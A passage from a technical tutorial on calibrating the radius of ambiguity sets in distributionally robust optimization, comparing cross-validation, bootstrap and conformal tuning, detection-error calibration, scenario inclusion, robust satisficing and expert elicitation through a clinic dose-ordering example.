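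| Split-conformal calibration | Distance from the nominal to the true distribution in many similar tasks | Coverage, and therefore reliability |

### Choosing the radius with the lowest held-out cost

The holdout method has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the records, often 20%, for validation.
2. For each candidate radius, solve the planning problem using only the remaining records.
3. Calculate the average cost of each resulting plan on the validation records.
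4. Keep the radius whose plan has the lowest average cost.

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the records into k groups and repeats these steps k times, each time with a different group as the validation data. There are two ways to combine the results. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn average the k best radii and solve the problem again with that average and all the records. Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, average each radius's costs over the k runs and keep the radius with the lowest average. The two methods can give very different radii. If the best radius is 0 in four runs and 10 in the fifth, averaging the radii gives 2, which may have done poorly in every run.

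Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested both holdout and cross-validation on portfolios of ten simulated assets, in which riskier assets had higher average returns. The investor wanted to minimize the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. They tried 28 candidate radii between 0 and 0.9 on 200 simulated data sets of each size. As the radius grew, the portfolios moved toward equal weights, and their true performance improved up to a critical radius and then got worse. Reliability rose steeply toward 100% near the same radius. This happened consistently in the simulations, but the paper has no proof that it must.

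With an 80/20 holdout, the robust portfolios tended to do better than portfolios chosen without robustness. Five-fold cross-validation improved them slightly and made their certificates considerably more reliable, but took five times as much computation. Part of its advantage comes from solving the final problem with all the records, whereas the holdout plan uses only 80% of them.

Held-out costs are noisy, so a small validation set often leads to the wrong radius. With the ordinary Wasserstein ball, the clinic's main choice is between orders of 60 and 84. If it compares the two on 20 new days, the order of 84 looks cheaper about 28% of the time, although its true cost is higher. Reducing this error rate to 5% would take roughly 190 days.

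Sometimes there is nothing to tune because every candidate radius gives the same plan. In Guo's newsvendor experiments, which set no upper limit on demand, all seven candidate radii led to the same order and so tied in all 100 validation comparisons. When held-out costs are flat across radii, an analyst should check whether the plans differ before treating the selected radius as meaningful.

### Tuning when there are predictors

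Many planners know something about the day ahead. The clinic might have a weather forecast or a count of recent flu cases. Kannan and colleagues use a regression to predict the outcome from such information and centre the ambiguity set on the prediction plus the regression's past errors. The radius then has to allow for mistakes in the regression as well as for a small sample. They compare three ways to choose it by cross-validation:

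- Ignore the predictors and tune the radius of an ordinary ball around the raw records.
- Refit the regression in each run and tune one radius for use under all conditions.
- Tune a separate radius for the conditions that the planner now faces. Few past days had exactly these conditions, so this method fits a second regression to the validation records and uses it to simulate outcomes under them.

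The test was again a ten-asset portfolio, now with 3, 10 or 100 predictors. Tuning one radius with the regression worked better than tuning on the raw records in almost every case, especially with many predictors and few records. It also beat the condition-specific radius when there were few records and predictors, but did worse when there were more of both.

The exception came when a linear regression was fitted to a quadratic relationship. With many records, the single radius then gave worse plans than no robustness, while the condition-specific radius still helped. The radius tuned on raw records has a different weakness here, because it shrinks to zero as records accumulate even though some error from using the wrong kind of regression remains.

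### Giving up a little reward for much less variance

A radius chosen only for its average result may be too small for a planner who also wants steady results. Gotoh and colleagues therefore estimate the mean and the variance of the reward for each candidate and choose between them by eye. They measure robustness with a number $\delta$ and choose the plan $x$ that maximizes

$$\min_Q\left\{\mathbb E_Q[f(x,Z)]+\frac1\delta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\right\},$$

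where $f$ is the reward. A larger $\delta$ makes it cheaper for the worst-case distribution to move away from the data. When $\delta$ is small, it corresponds to a KL radius of about $\delta^2\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward. Their procedure uses the bootstrap:

1. Draw $n$ records with replacement from the original $n$.
2. For each candidate $\delta$, find the robust plan for this resample.
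3. Calculate the mean and variance of that plan's reward over the original records.
4. Repeat many times. For each $\delta$, average the means and the variances, and add to the variance the spread of the means between resamples.
5. Plot the variance against the mean, and stop increasing $\delta$ where further cuts in variance begin to cost a lot of reward.

The theory behind this covers small $\delta$ and large samples. If the best plan lies inside the allowed range, the two quantities are approximately

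$$\text{mean}(\delta)\approx\text{mean}(0)-\tfrac12C\delta^2,\qquad \text{variance}(\delta)\approx\text{variance}(0)-2C\delta,$$

with the same constant $C$ in both. Each unit of average reward given up therefore removes about $4/\delta$ units of variance: 40 at $\delta=0.1$ and 20 at $\delta=0.2$. The ordinary plan already sits at the top of the curve of average reward, where the curve is flat, so a small change of plan costs almost nothing. The variance usually has a slope at that point, so the same small change can reduce it noticeably.

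In one test, Gotoh and colleagues chose among ten industry portfolios using 50 months of returns from 1968 to 1972. Tuning for average reward alone led to $\delta=0$, or no robustness. The plot suggested a value between 2 and 5. KL sets with confidence levels from 90% to 99% corresponded to values from 30 to 33, where the investor gave up much of the expected reward for little further reduction in variance. The same pattern appeared in three later 50-month periods.

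None of the procedures described so far produces a certificate. They rank plans by their performance on held-out data, and the best available plan can still have a robust value far too low to serve as a bound on its expected cost. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that tuning for performance can sacrifice reliability.

### Tuning for the certificate

To get a reliable certificate, the analyst has to test the robust value itself. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do this with a bootstrap:

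1. Draw $n$ records with replacement. In a large sample, this leaves out about 37% of the original records, which become the validation data.
2. For each candidate radius, solve the planning problem on the resample. Note its robust value and the plan's average cost on the left-out records.
3. Repeat this for many resamples. They use 50.
4. Take the smallest radius at which the robust value was at least as high as the left-out cost in a share $1-\beta$ of the resamples.
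5. Solve the problem with this radius and all the original records.

In the portfolio experiment, the targets were 90% and 75%, and the true reliability was noticeably above both. The paper suggests that the resamples depend on each other, which may bias the chosen radius.

The rule is also cautious for a simpler reason: it overestimates sampling error. Suppose there is only one plan, and its cost has standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over $n$ records then misses the true cost by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The bootstrap rule measures the gap between a resample and the records left out of it, and in large samples the standard deviation of this gap is $\sqrt{2+e}$, or 2.17, times as large. A safety margin tuned for 90% reliability would then give 99.7%, and one tuned for 75% would give 93%. This cannot fully explain the portfolio results, because when Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tuned a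 fixed safety margin for the non-robust portfolio in the same way, its reliability came close to the target.

The tuned radii were far less conservative than those given by the Fournier–Guillin formula. With ten assets, the radii from holdout, cross-validation and the bootstrap still shrank roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving them took only about four times as much data.

### Three radii for the same six records

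The radius with the lowest true cost, the smallest radius with a true certificate and the radius chosen by cross-validation can all be different. A theorem in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) lets us compare them by hand for the clinic. Quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile of an outcome. The clinic's order is the simplest example, an 80th percentile with no predictors.

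When the ball measures moves by their root mean square, the radius can change the order even without a ceiling on demand. Zhang and colleagues show that a radius of $\varepsilon$ then raises the estimate of the percentile $\alpha$ by

$$\frac{2\alpha-1}{2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}\,\varepsilon.$$

For the clinic, this means an order of $60+0.75\varepsilon$ and a robust value of $20+2\varepsilon$. The ceiling of 100 doses has no effect until the radius reaches 15.

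| Radius | What happens there | Order | Robust value | True expected cost | Average held-out cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No robustness | 60 | 20 | 34 | 29.3 |
| 6.4 | Certificate becomes true | 64.8 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 29.3 |
| 10.5 | Set contains the true distribution | 67.9 | 41 | 32.0 | 29.3 |
| 13.3 | True cost is lowest | 70 | 46.7 | 31.5 | 29.3 |

The last column comes from cross-validation. The clinic sets an order using four of the six records, tests it on the other two and averages the cost over all 15 ways to divide the records. The average is the same for every radius from 0 to 13.3, so cross-validation doesn't help the clinic choose among them. If its software breaks ties by choosing the smallest radius, the clinic gets the highest true cost in the table and the only false certificate.

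The radius that gives the lowest cost here is about twice the one that makes the certificate true. With the ordinary Wasserstein ball, the cost at a radius of zero was among the lowest. Even with the same records, we can therefore infer little about the radius needed for one purpose from the radius that works well for another.

In quantile regression, a Wasserstein ball has almost the same effect as a penalty on large coefficients, so a common shortcut is to tune the penalty with standard software and convert it to a radius. Zhang and colleagues show that the coefficients on the predictors agree, but the intercept does not if the ball measures moves by their root mean square. The shortcut leaves out the upward adjustment in the formula above, so it would leave the clinic's order at 60. The adjustment lowers the true cost when the data underestimate a high percentile, as the clinic's records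 do.

### Split-conformal calibration across many tasks

An organization that solves many similar planning problems can learn from past ones how large the radius needs to be. A chain of clinics, for example, might have one problem for each location. Call each problem a task, with its own records and its own true distribution. Guo adapts a method called split-conformal prediction to this situation:

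1. Use one group of tasks to train a model that predicts the distance between the nominal and true distributions. The inputs are things the planner can observe, such as the number of records and how variable they are.
2. For $T$ other tasks, subtract the predicted distance from the actual one.
3. Sort these errors and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(T+1)(1-\beta)$ rounded up.
4. For a new task, use the predicted distance plus this error as the radius, or zero if the sum is negative.

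The method assumes that the new task and the $T$ calibration tasks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new task's error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $T+1$ errors, so it is no larger than the chosen calibration error with probability at least $k/(T+1)$, which is at least $1-\beta$. This guarantee holds for distributions of any shape and even for a poor prediction model, which only makes the radius larger.

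A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration tasks and a 99% guarantee at least 99. With fewer tasks, $k$ is larger than $T$ and the radius is infinite. Guo's backtest on real stock and fund returns had only 12 calibration tasks for each decision, so the correct 95% radius was infinite.

A harder requirement is knowing the actual distance for each calibration task, since the true distribution is usually unknown. One solution is to simulate the tasks. Another is to use a substitute for the distance that is rarely too small. If the substitute falls below the actual distance with probability at most $\gamma$, coverage is still at least $1-\beta-\gamma$.

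Guo's largest experiment used 25,000 simulated newsvendor tasks, with 1,000 for each combination of five types of demand distribution and five sample sizes from 20 to 500. The target was 95% coverage. Regret is how much more a plan costs than the best possible plan.

| Centre and radius | Coverage | Average radius | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
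| Predictive model, learned radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Predictive model, conformal radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Predictive model, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The conformal radius met the target, but so did the learned radius before the correction. The correction guards against a bad prediction model, and the model here was good. Regret is higher in the last three rows because those sets are centred on a predictive model, which led to worse orders than centring them on the records. The radius did not contribute, because it cannot change the order in this problem.

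The 95.5% coverage is an average over all 25 combinations of demand and sample size. Coverage in individual combinations ranged from 84.4% to 98.3%, and was clearly below 95% in several with few records and contaminated data. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to a task drawn at random from the whole mixture. A clinic that knows its records are few and unreliable should calibrate on tasks like its own.

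Planners often replace a predictive model with a limited number of simulated scenarios, which adds another error. When Guo kept the radius fixed and used as many scenarios as there were records, coverage was only 87.5%. With ten times as many scenarios, it rose to 94.2%, still just short of the target. Calibration should therefore measure the distance from the scenarios the planner will actually use.

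### Better coverage without better decisions

In a second experiment, Guo simulated 4,000 portfolio tasks with five assets and 25 records each. Conformal calibration raised measured coverage from 80.9% to 95.3%, but average regret stayed the same to six digits, as it did with a fixed radius eight times as large. This is probably because all these radii were large enough to produce an equally weighted portfolio. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn report that beyond some finite radius, the robust portfolio stays at equal weights.

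The bootstrap radius had 0% coverage in the same experiment, but every method's certificate, including the bootstrap's, was true in every task. For an investor who only wanted a certificate, the calibration made the radius more than four times as large for no benefit.

The coverage figures for portfolios are approximate because exact Wasserstein distances are slow to compute in several dimensions. Guo used a faster approximation on 64 points. In ten cases where the approximation converged and an exact calculation was available, it was off by 25% on average. The newsvendor results do not have this problem, since the distance in one dimension is easy to calculate accurately.

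Calibration also fails when new tasks differ from those used to calibrate. In another simulation, a model predicted returns from current conditions, with the radius again set for 95% coverage. Coverage was 94.7% under familiar conditions, 76.2% when conditions were in a higher range than in the data used to fit the model, and 19.4% when the model had the wrong form. Conformal methods for drifting data replace exchangeability with other assumptions.

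In the backtest on real returns, a safety margin replaced the infinite conformal radius. For a set of 49 US industry portfolios, the margin raised the share of months with a high enough robust value from 87.5% to 91.7%, while the annual return after costs went from 10.39% to 10.38%.

### Validation data that flatter the winner

The optimizer's curse also applies to choosing a radius. The lowest held-out cost is too optimistic as a forecast because the analyst picked it for being low.

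Suppose ten candidate radii lead to ten different plans that all truly cost 31.5 a day, the lowest cost the clinic can achieve. Each plan's average cost over 20 validation days has a standard error of about 7. If the ten errors were independent, the lowest of these averages would be about 11 too low on average. In practice, the errors are similar because the plans share the same validation days. With a correlation of 0.9, the lowest average would still be too low by about 3.5, or 11% of the true cost.

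The remedy is to keep some records out of the tuning and use them once, after choosing the radius. The plan's average cost on these test records plus 1.645 standard errors can also serve as an approximate 95% certificate, without any ambiguity set. With 50 test days, the margin added for the clinic's order of 60 is about 10. If the clinic has few records, it may not be able to spare 50 days. The test records also become validation records if the analyst adjusts the radius after seeing the result.

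### Disasters missing from every fold

Dividing the records into groups does not reveal outcomes that never occurred. If the clinic's six days include no outbreak, no training or validation group contains one, so protecting against outbreaks cannot improve a radius's validation score. The bootstrap has the same problem. It also affects the certificate, since a robust value high enough for every left-out record may be far below the true cost.

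When the data contain only one disaster, the chosen radius depends on the tuning rule. Suppose a disaster that costs an unprotected plan 1 million happens once in 1,000 days. In five-fold cross-validation, it adds 5,000 a day to that plan's average cost in one fold and nothing in the other four. The best radius may then be large in that fold and near zero in the others, and averaging the five radii can produce one too small to change the plan. If the analyst instead averages each radius's cost across the folds and picks the lowest, the disaster still adds 1,000 a day to the cost of an unprotected plan. Even then, the choice rests on a single record and could easily have been different.

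The clinic needs 29 days of records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one outbreak, and 299 days to have the same chance of seeing an event that happens on 1% of days. With fewer records, the analyst should not let tuning push the radius below a minimum set some other way, such as the rule-of-three radius for a likelihood set.

### How many trials support a reliability claim

The number 299 also answers a different question: how many successful tests does it take to support the claim that a certificate fails less than 1% of the time? If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure would be at most $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% when

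$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99}=298.1,$$

so the claim needs 299 clean trials at 95% confidence. One failure raises the requirement to 473 trials.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good procedure can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the claimed limit, the chance of passing all 299 trials is 22%. At a rate of 0.1%, it is 74%. Anyone planning a test should therefore decide beforehand to run more trials and allow a few failures.

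Each trial has to repeat the whole procedure, from collecting a new data set and tuning the radius to solving for the plan and comparing its true cost with its robust value. For the clinic, 299 trials with six records each would take 1,794 days, plus the time to measure each plan's true cost. Fifty bootstrap resamples from the same six days do not count as 50 trials, because anything missing from those days is missing from every resample. A simulator can supply thousands of independent trials, but they support the claim only for the distributions in the simulator.

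Testing several radii on the same trials makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. With ten candidates, each radius must pass 528 trials without a failure to keep the overall chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. The analyst can instead fix the order of testing in advance, for example from the largest radius to the smallest, stop at the first radius with a failure, and use the last one that passed. Each radius then needs only 299 trials without a failure.

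## Setting the radius by expert judgment

Some planners have too few records to tune a radius or to get a useful one from a concentration bound. A new power plant has no operating history. Eighty years of river records have a 45% chance of containing no hundred-year flood. An economist studying a national economy has only one history and cannot rerun it. In such cases, someone has to judge how wrong the nominal distribution could be.

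It is better to ask an expert about things they know and calculate the radius from the answers than to ask whether the radius should be 0.03 nats. For a normally distributed quantity, a KL ball of that size allows the mean to move by a quarter of a standard deviation. For a disaster with a nominal probability of 0.1%, it allows that probability to rise to 1.6%. Few people could judge whether both changes are plausible. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) raises the same difficulty about radii in general, because a distance between distributions is hard to translate into real-world values.

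### Models that the data could not rule out

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, studied investors who distrust their own model of the economy. To keep that distrust reasonable, they proposed that an investor should worry about another model only if its detection error probability is high, meaning that a statistician with the available data could easily confuse it with the nominal model. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, also recommend this criterion for keeping the amount of robustness plausible. It fits the wider use of robust control in economics described in their book *Robustness* (2007).

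For two normal distributions with the same variance, the calculation is short:

1. Measure everything in standard deviations. The nominal mean is 0, the alternative mean is $\delta$, and both models are equally likely beforehand.
2. The statistician sees $n$ independent observations and picks the model under which they are more likely. This means picking the alternative if the sample average is above $\delta/2$.
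3. The sample average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so the chance of an error is $\Phi(-\delta\sqrt n/2)$ whichever model is true. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.
4. Setting this equal to the chosen error rate $p$ gives $\delta=2z_p/\sqrt n$, where a standard normal variable exceeds $z_p$ with probability $p$.
5. The divergence between the two models is $\delta^2/2$ per observation in either direction, so the radius is

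$$r=\frac{2z_p^2}{n}.$$

With an error rate of 10% and 100 observations, $z_p$ is 1.28, the shift is 0.26 standard deviations and the radius is 0.033 nats.

| Detection error rate | Shift in the mean, 100 observations | Radius (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 standard deviations | 0.054 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.033 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.014 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.0055 |

A lower error rate gives a larger radius, because the set then includes models that are easier to distinguish from the nominal model.

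The exact error is hard to calculate for complicated models, so Anderson and colleagues also use an upper bound, which is $\tfrac12e^{-n\delta^2/8}$ for two normal distributions. The bound is loose. With 200 observations and a shift of 0.18, it is 22.2%, while the actual error is 10.2%. An analyst who set the bound to 10% would get a radius of $6.4/n$, about twice the correct one, and the statistician would then confuse the two models less than 4% of the time. Simulating the error avoids this problem. Anderson and colleagues did so for a distortion of the same size in a model of household saving, where the shift depends on the state of the economy, and found an error of 7.2%.

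The normal formula also fails for rare events. If the nominal distribution has no outbreaks and the alternative has them with probability $u$ each day, the statistician errs only when $n$ days pass without an outbreak under the alternative, so the average error is $\tfrac12(1-u)^n$. At an error rate of 10%, the radius for the likelihood set is $\log(5)/n$, or about $1.6/n$, which is about half what the normal formula gives. For the clinic's six days, the radius is 0.27 nats, which allows outbreaks on up to 24% of days.

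### How many observations to assume

The radius is inversely proportional to $n$, so the choice of $n$ matters as much as the error rate. Anderson and colleagues set $n$ to the length of the historical record, about 200 quarters. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) uses a minimum error rate of 20% and sets $n$ to 240 periods so that its results are comparable with earlier work. Matching earlier work is reasonable for comparing papers, but it gives a planner no reason to choose 240.

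Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, instead define $n$ as the number of future periods over which the analyst expects the structure of the model to stay the same. They imagine a test at the end of that time with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the nominal model, and they include every alternative that the test would detect less than 80% of the time. This gives a total radius of 3.08 nats, or 0.031 per observation over 100 periods, which is almost the same as the radius from a 10% detection error. The shift may vary randomly over time within the bound. A constant shift at the bound is the easiest to detect, so it determines the radius.

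Balter and Pelsser's radius does not account for how poorly past data may have determined the nominal model. They argue that those data have already gone into the model and cannot guarantee a robust decision in the future. A clinic that expects a stable year ahead would therefore use $n=365$ and get a radius of 0.008 nats, even if its nominal distribution came from six days of data. Setting $n=6$ would give 0.51 nats. When the nominal distribution comes from a small sample, the size of that sample is the safer choice for $n$.

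The two approaches also differ in what they test. Anderson and colleagues find the worst-case model for a particular plan and check how easily a statistician could detect it, so a different plan may need a different setting. Balter and Pelsser fix the set before looking at any decision. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) likewise calibrates one value per model to compare estimators. A fixed set is easier to defend when several people will use it.

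Anderson and colleagues admit that their statistician's problem is artificially simple. The statistician chooses between only two models, treats them as equally likely and counts both kinds of error as equally bad. The problem also leaves out how much harm an error would do. A model that is hard to detect may make no difference to the plan, and one that is easy to detect with a century of data may ruin a planner who has only ten years of data. Anderson and colleagues suggest studying the losses from misspecification as well.

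### Naming the scenarios that the set must contain

An expert who cannot judge a radius can often describe what might go wrong. Scenario inclusion turns such descriptions into a radius. The expert describes each scenario, including how often it would happen and what the outcomes would be. The analyst writes each scenario as a probability distribution, computes its distance from the nominal distribution, and uses the largest distance as the radius.

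For the clinic, suppose a nurse names four possibilities. The last column gives the two sizes of the moment-based set.

| Scenario | Wasserstein (doses) | Likelihood set (nats) | $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak on 10% of days, demand 100 | 5.2 | 0.105 | 0.14, 2.31 |
| Outbreak on 20% of days, demand 100 | 10.3 | 0.223 | 0.57, 3.63 |
| Nobody comes on 30% of days | 14.5 | 0.357 | 1.11, 4.41 |
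| A nearby clinic closes, 10 more doses every day | 10.0 | infinite | 0.53, 1.53 |

The infinite entry shows the likelihood set is the wrong family for a planner who fears a steady rise in demand. Every distribution in that set gives positive probability to each recorded demand, but a demand of 30 never occurs after the rise. The KL ball is worse because it contains none of the four scenarios at any radius.

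The description of a scenario should include how often it happens, because "an outbreak" alone has no distance from the nominal distribution. An outbreak every day would be 51.7 doses away. Breuer and Csiszár, whose stress tests Balter and Pelsser discuss, likewise treat each scenario as a distribution over outcomes and leave out scenarios that are too implausible.

Including a scenario in the set guarantees that the plan's expected cost under that scenario won't exceed the robust value, but the plan may still suit the scenario poorly. A Wasserstein radius of 14.5 covers all four scenarios, and the planner orders 84 doses with a robust value of 53.5. If nobody comes on 30% of days, this order costs about 18 a day more than an order of 60. A ball large enough to include the quiet days also contains outbreaks more severe than any the nurse named, and the planner protects against those too.

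The clinic could instead plan only for the named scenarios. If these are the 10% outbreak and the quiet days, an order of 63 minimizes the worst-case cost, at 33.25 a day in either case. This is much lower than a robust value of 53.5, but the plan gives no protection against anything the nurse forgot. The list is preferable if it is close to complete, and the ball is preferable if the expert's scenarios are examples of a wider danger.

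### Working back from an acceptable cost

A manager may know the clinic's budget even if nobody can say how wrong the records are. The analyst can use the budget to calculate the break-even radius, the largest radius at which the plan's robust value stays within the budget. With a budget of 40 a day, the break-even radius is 5 doses for an order of 60, 4.6 for an order of 70 and 2.6 for an order of 84.

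An expert can more easily judge a concrete example, such as the worst-case distribution at the break-even radius. In one such distribution for the order of 60, a day with a demand of 100 replaces the busiest of the six recorded days, which had a demand of 70. If the expert thinks demand could reach 100 on one day in six, the budget is not safe. Otherwise, the analyst should still show the expert a few other distributions near the same radius, since there are usually many ways to breach a budget.

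The planner can also choose the plan with the largest break-even radius. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* describes this as a way to rewrite classical robust problems by fixing the cost and looking for the largest set. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) applies this to plans that must meet several requirements at once with high probability. It compares maximizing the radius with minimizing the allowed probability of failure, both under a cost limit. Maximizing the radius was generally easier to compute and gave slightly more robust plans on new data.

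A radius sweep shows more than a single break-even point does. The analyst solves the problem at many radii and plots the plan, its nominal cost and its robust value. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recommend plotting the nominal cost against the sensitivity, which is the rate at which the worst-case cost first rises as the radius grows from zero. For the clinic's order of 60, the nominal cost is 20 and each dose of radius adds 4 to the worst-case cost. For the order of 84, the nominal cost is 35.7 and each dose adds 1.7 at first. If every reduction in sensitivity raises the nominal cost this much, it may be better to change the system than to debate the radius. In an inventory example, Gotoh and colleagues improve the trade-off with a contract that lets the buyer return unsold stock.

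A sweep can be slow for large problems. Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026), in *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solve only for the plan at radius zero and the plan that ignores the data, then search the straight line between them. On new data, this achieved 85–110% of the improvement from Wasserstein planning in a newsvendor problem with several products, and 45–70% in appointment scheduling. They choose the point on the line by cross-validation, but an expert could also choose it. For the clinic, the line runs from 60 to 80 doses, and a number of doses is easier to discuss than a radius.

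### Setting a target instead of a radius

Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a target cost. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the planner for an acceptable cost $\tau$, somewhat above the lowest nominal cost. The method then finds the plan with the smallest $k$ for which

$$\mathbb E_Q[h(x,Z)]\le\tau+k\,W(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q.$$

The number $k$, the plan's fragility, limits how far the cost can exceed the target for each unit of error in the nominal distribution. The limit applies to every distribution but is looser for those further from the nominal one. Long and colleagues suggest setting the target a certain percentage above the lowest nominal cost, and the clinic's lowest nominal cost is 20.

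| Target | Above the lowest nominal cost | Order | Fragility | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 60 | 4.00 | 34.0 |
| 25 | 25% | 66.3 | 3.21 | 32.4 |
| 28 | 40% | 70.1 | 2.74 | 31.6 |
| 30 | 50% | 72.6 | 2.42 | 32.8 |
| 40 | 100% | 83.9 | 0.98 | 38.5 |

The order rises steadily with the target, whereas with a Wasserstein radius it jumps from 60 to 84. All the orders in between are tied at a radius of 6.33 doses and are worse than 60 or 84 at nearby radii. Testing radii in steps of one dose would therefore miss the best order, 70. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) proves for a pricing problem that every target corresponds to some radius and every radius to some target, but finding the match is difficult. For the clinic, all targets between 20 and 39 match the same radius.

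This may help to explain some of the experimental results. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) reports that the plans Long and colleagues obtained by varying the target dominated those from varying the radius. Li and colleagues found satisficing less sensitive to tuning. But the advantage depends on the problem. Without a ceiling on demand, every order has a fragility of 4, so satisficing cannot choose among the orders that meet the target.

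Satisficing also differs from maximizing the break-even radius. With a cost limit of 40 a day, an order of 60 doses has the largest break-even radius, but satisficing gives an order of about 84. The order of 60 stays within the limit for larger errors than the order of 84 does, but its cost rises quickly after that. At a distance of 20 doses, it can cost 92 a day, compared with 59 for the order of 84. The order of 60 is therefore better if the budget is hard, and the order of 84 if the clinic may exceed the budget at a price.

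An analyst who sets a target still needs a radius to get a certificate. Ramachandra and colleagues show that the probability of the true cost exceeding $\tau+kr$ is at most the probability that the true distribution is more than $r$ away. To quantify the latter, the analyst needs the same concentration bound as before. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) also starts from a target, but it limits how far the realized outcome, rather than the expected cost, misses that target.

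Researchers at RAND developed a related form of robust satisficing for long-term policy. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) worry that this rule may seem sensible only because people implicitly assign probabilities to the possible futures, which the rule was supposed to avoid. The same worry applies to a break-even radius, because whether 5 doses is reassuring depends on how likely a larger error is, and the calculation doesn't provide that probability.

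### Asking several experts

Experts are often overconfident in the probabilities they give. In Alpert and Raiffa's 1982 study, business students gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer, but about 43% of the answers fell outside, instead of 2%. Feedback reduced this to roughly a fifth. Professionals can do just as badly. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from financial executives, whose 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Forecasts made in the same quarter share one outcome, so this figure rests on far fewer than 13,300 independent events, but the shortfall is very large.

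Weather forecasters are much better calibrated. Murphy and Winkler reported in 1977 that it rained about as often as US forecasters predicted. Forecasters learn the outcome within a day and make the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year. Experts on rare disasters have neither advantage, so their intervals probably need more correction.

If the executives' errors were normal and centred on the right value, their intervals would have to be 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of returns. A Wasserstein radius based on a shift of that width would grow by the same factor. A KL radius grows with the square of the shift, so it would have to be 7.5 times as large.

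Structured elicitation is meant to reduce such errors before they affect the radius. Experts first answer alone, so that the most senior person's answer does not become everyone's starting point. They then compare reasons and revise their answers privately. Questions about frequencies work better than questions about distributions. For example, the analyst can ask, "In the next 100 days, on how many could demand reach 100 doses?" The analyst also asks for a low and a high figure, and how sure the expert is that the true value lies between them.

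The rule for combining the experts' answers can change the plan. Suppose five experts put the highest plausible outbreak rate at 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 30%. The median gives a Wasserstein radius of 5.2 doses and an order of 60 doses. The average, 13%, gives a radius of 6.7 and an order of 84. The highest answer gives a radius of 15.5 and also an order of 84. Before choosing a rule, the analyst should find out why one expert said 30%, because that expert may know about a danger the others missed.

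Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. An expert scores well by giving intervals that contain the truth as often as claimed and are narrow enough to be useful. Even ten questions are informative. An expert whose 90% intervals are accurate has a 1.3% chance of missing four or more, whereas one whose 90% intervals contain the truth half the time has an 83% chance.

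Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) compared several ways of producing a single best estimate, using data on 530 experts and 580 test questions from the experts' own fields. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on averaging their medians by 46%. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling whole distributions, which needs no test questions. These figures describe best estimates, but a radius depends on the tails. Test questions are less informative there because a few dozen answers contain almost no one-in-a-thousand events.

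### No coverage guarantee

A radius set by judgment has no proven coverage, because no theorem limits how often a nurse's worst scenario will be too mild. A detection error rate of 10% does not mean 90% coverage either. With 100 possible outcomes and 1,000 records, that rate gives a radius of only 0.0033 nats, far below the typical distance of 0.05 nats between the empirical and true distributions. Detection error works better when the nominal distribution is a simple model with few parameters.

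The usual reply is that statistical radii depend on judgment too. The formulas for Wasserstein and moment-based sets need a bound on the tails, the support or demand, and all assume that the future will resemble past data. Gotoh and colleagues also see no reason to expect a confidence level such as 95% to produce good results on new data.

This reply is fair, but a radius derived from a theorem is still easier to check than one set by judgment. The theorem separates its assumptions from its conclusion, so a critic can challenge the ceiling on demand and recalculate the radius, which isn't possible with a bare judgment. An analyst can narrow the difference by recording the question, each expert's answer, the pooling rule and the conversion into a radius. If the same experts judge many radii, their track record also becomes evidence, although supporting a claimed failure rate below 5% would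 again require 59 successes in a row.

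## Setting radii for plans with many steps

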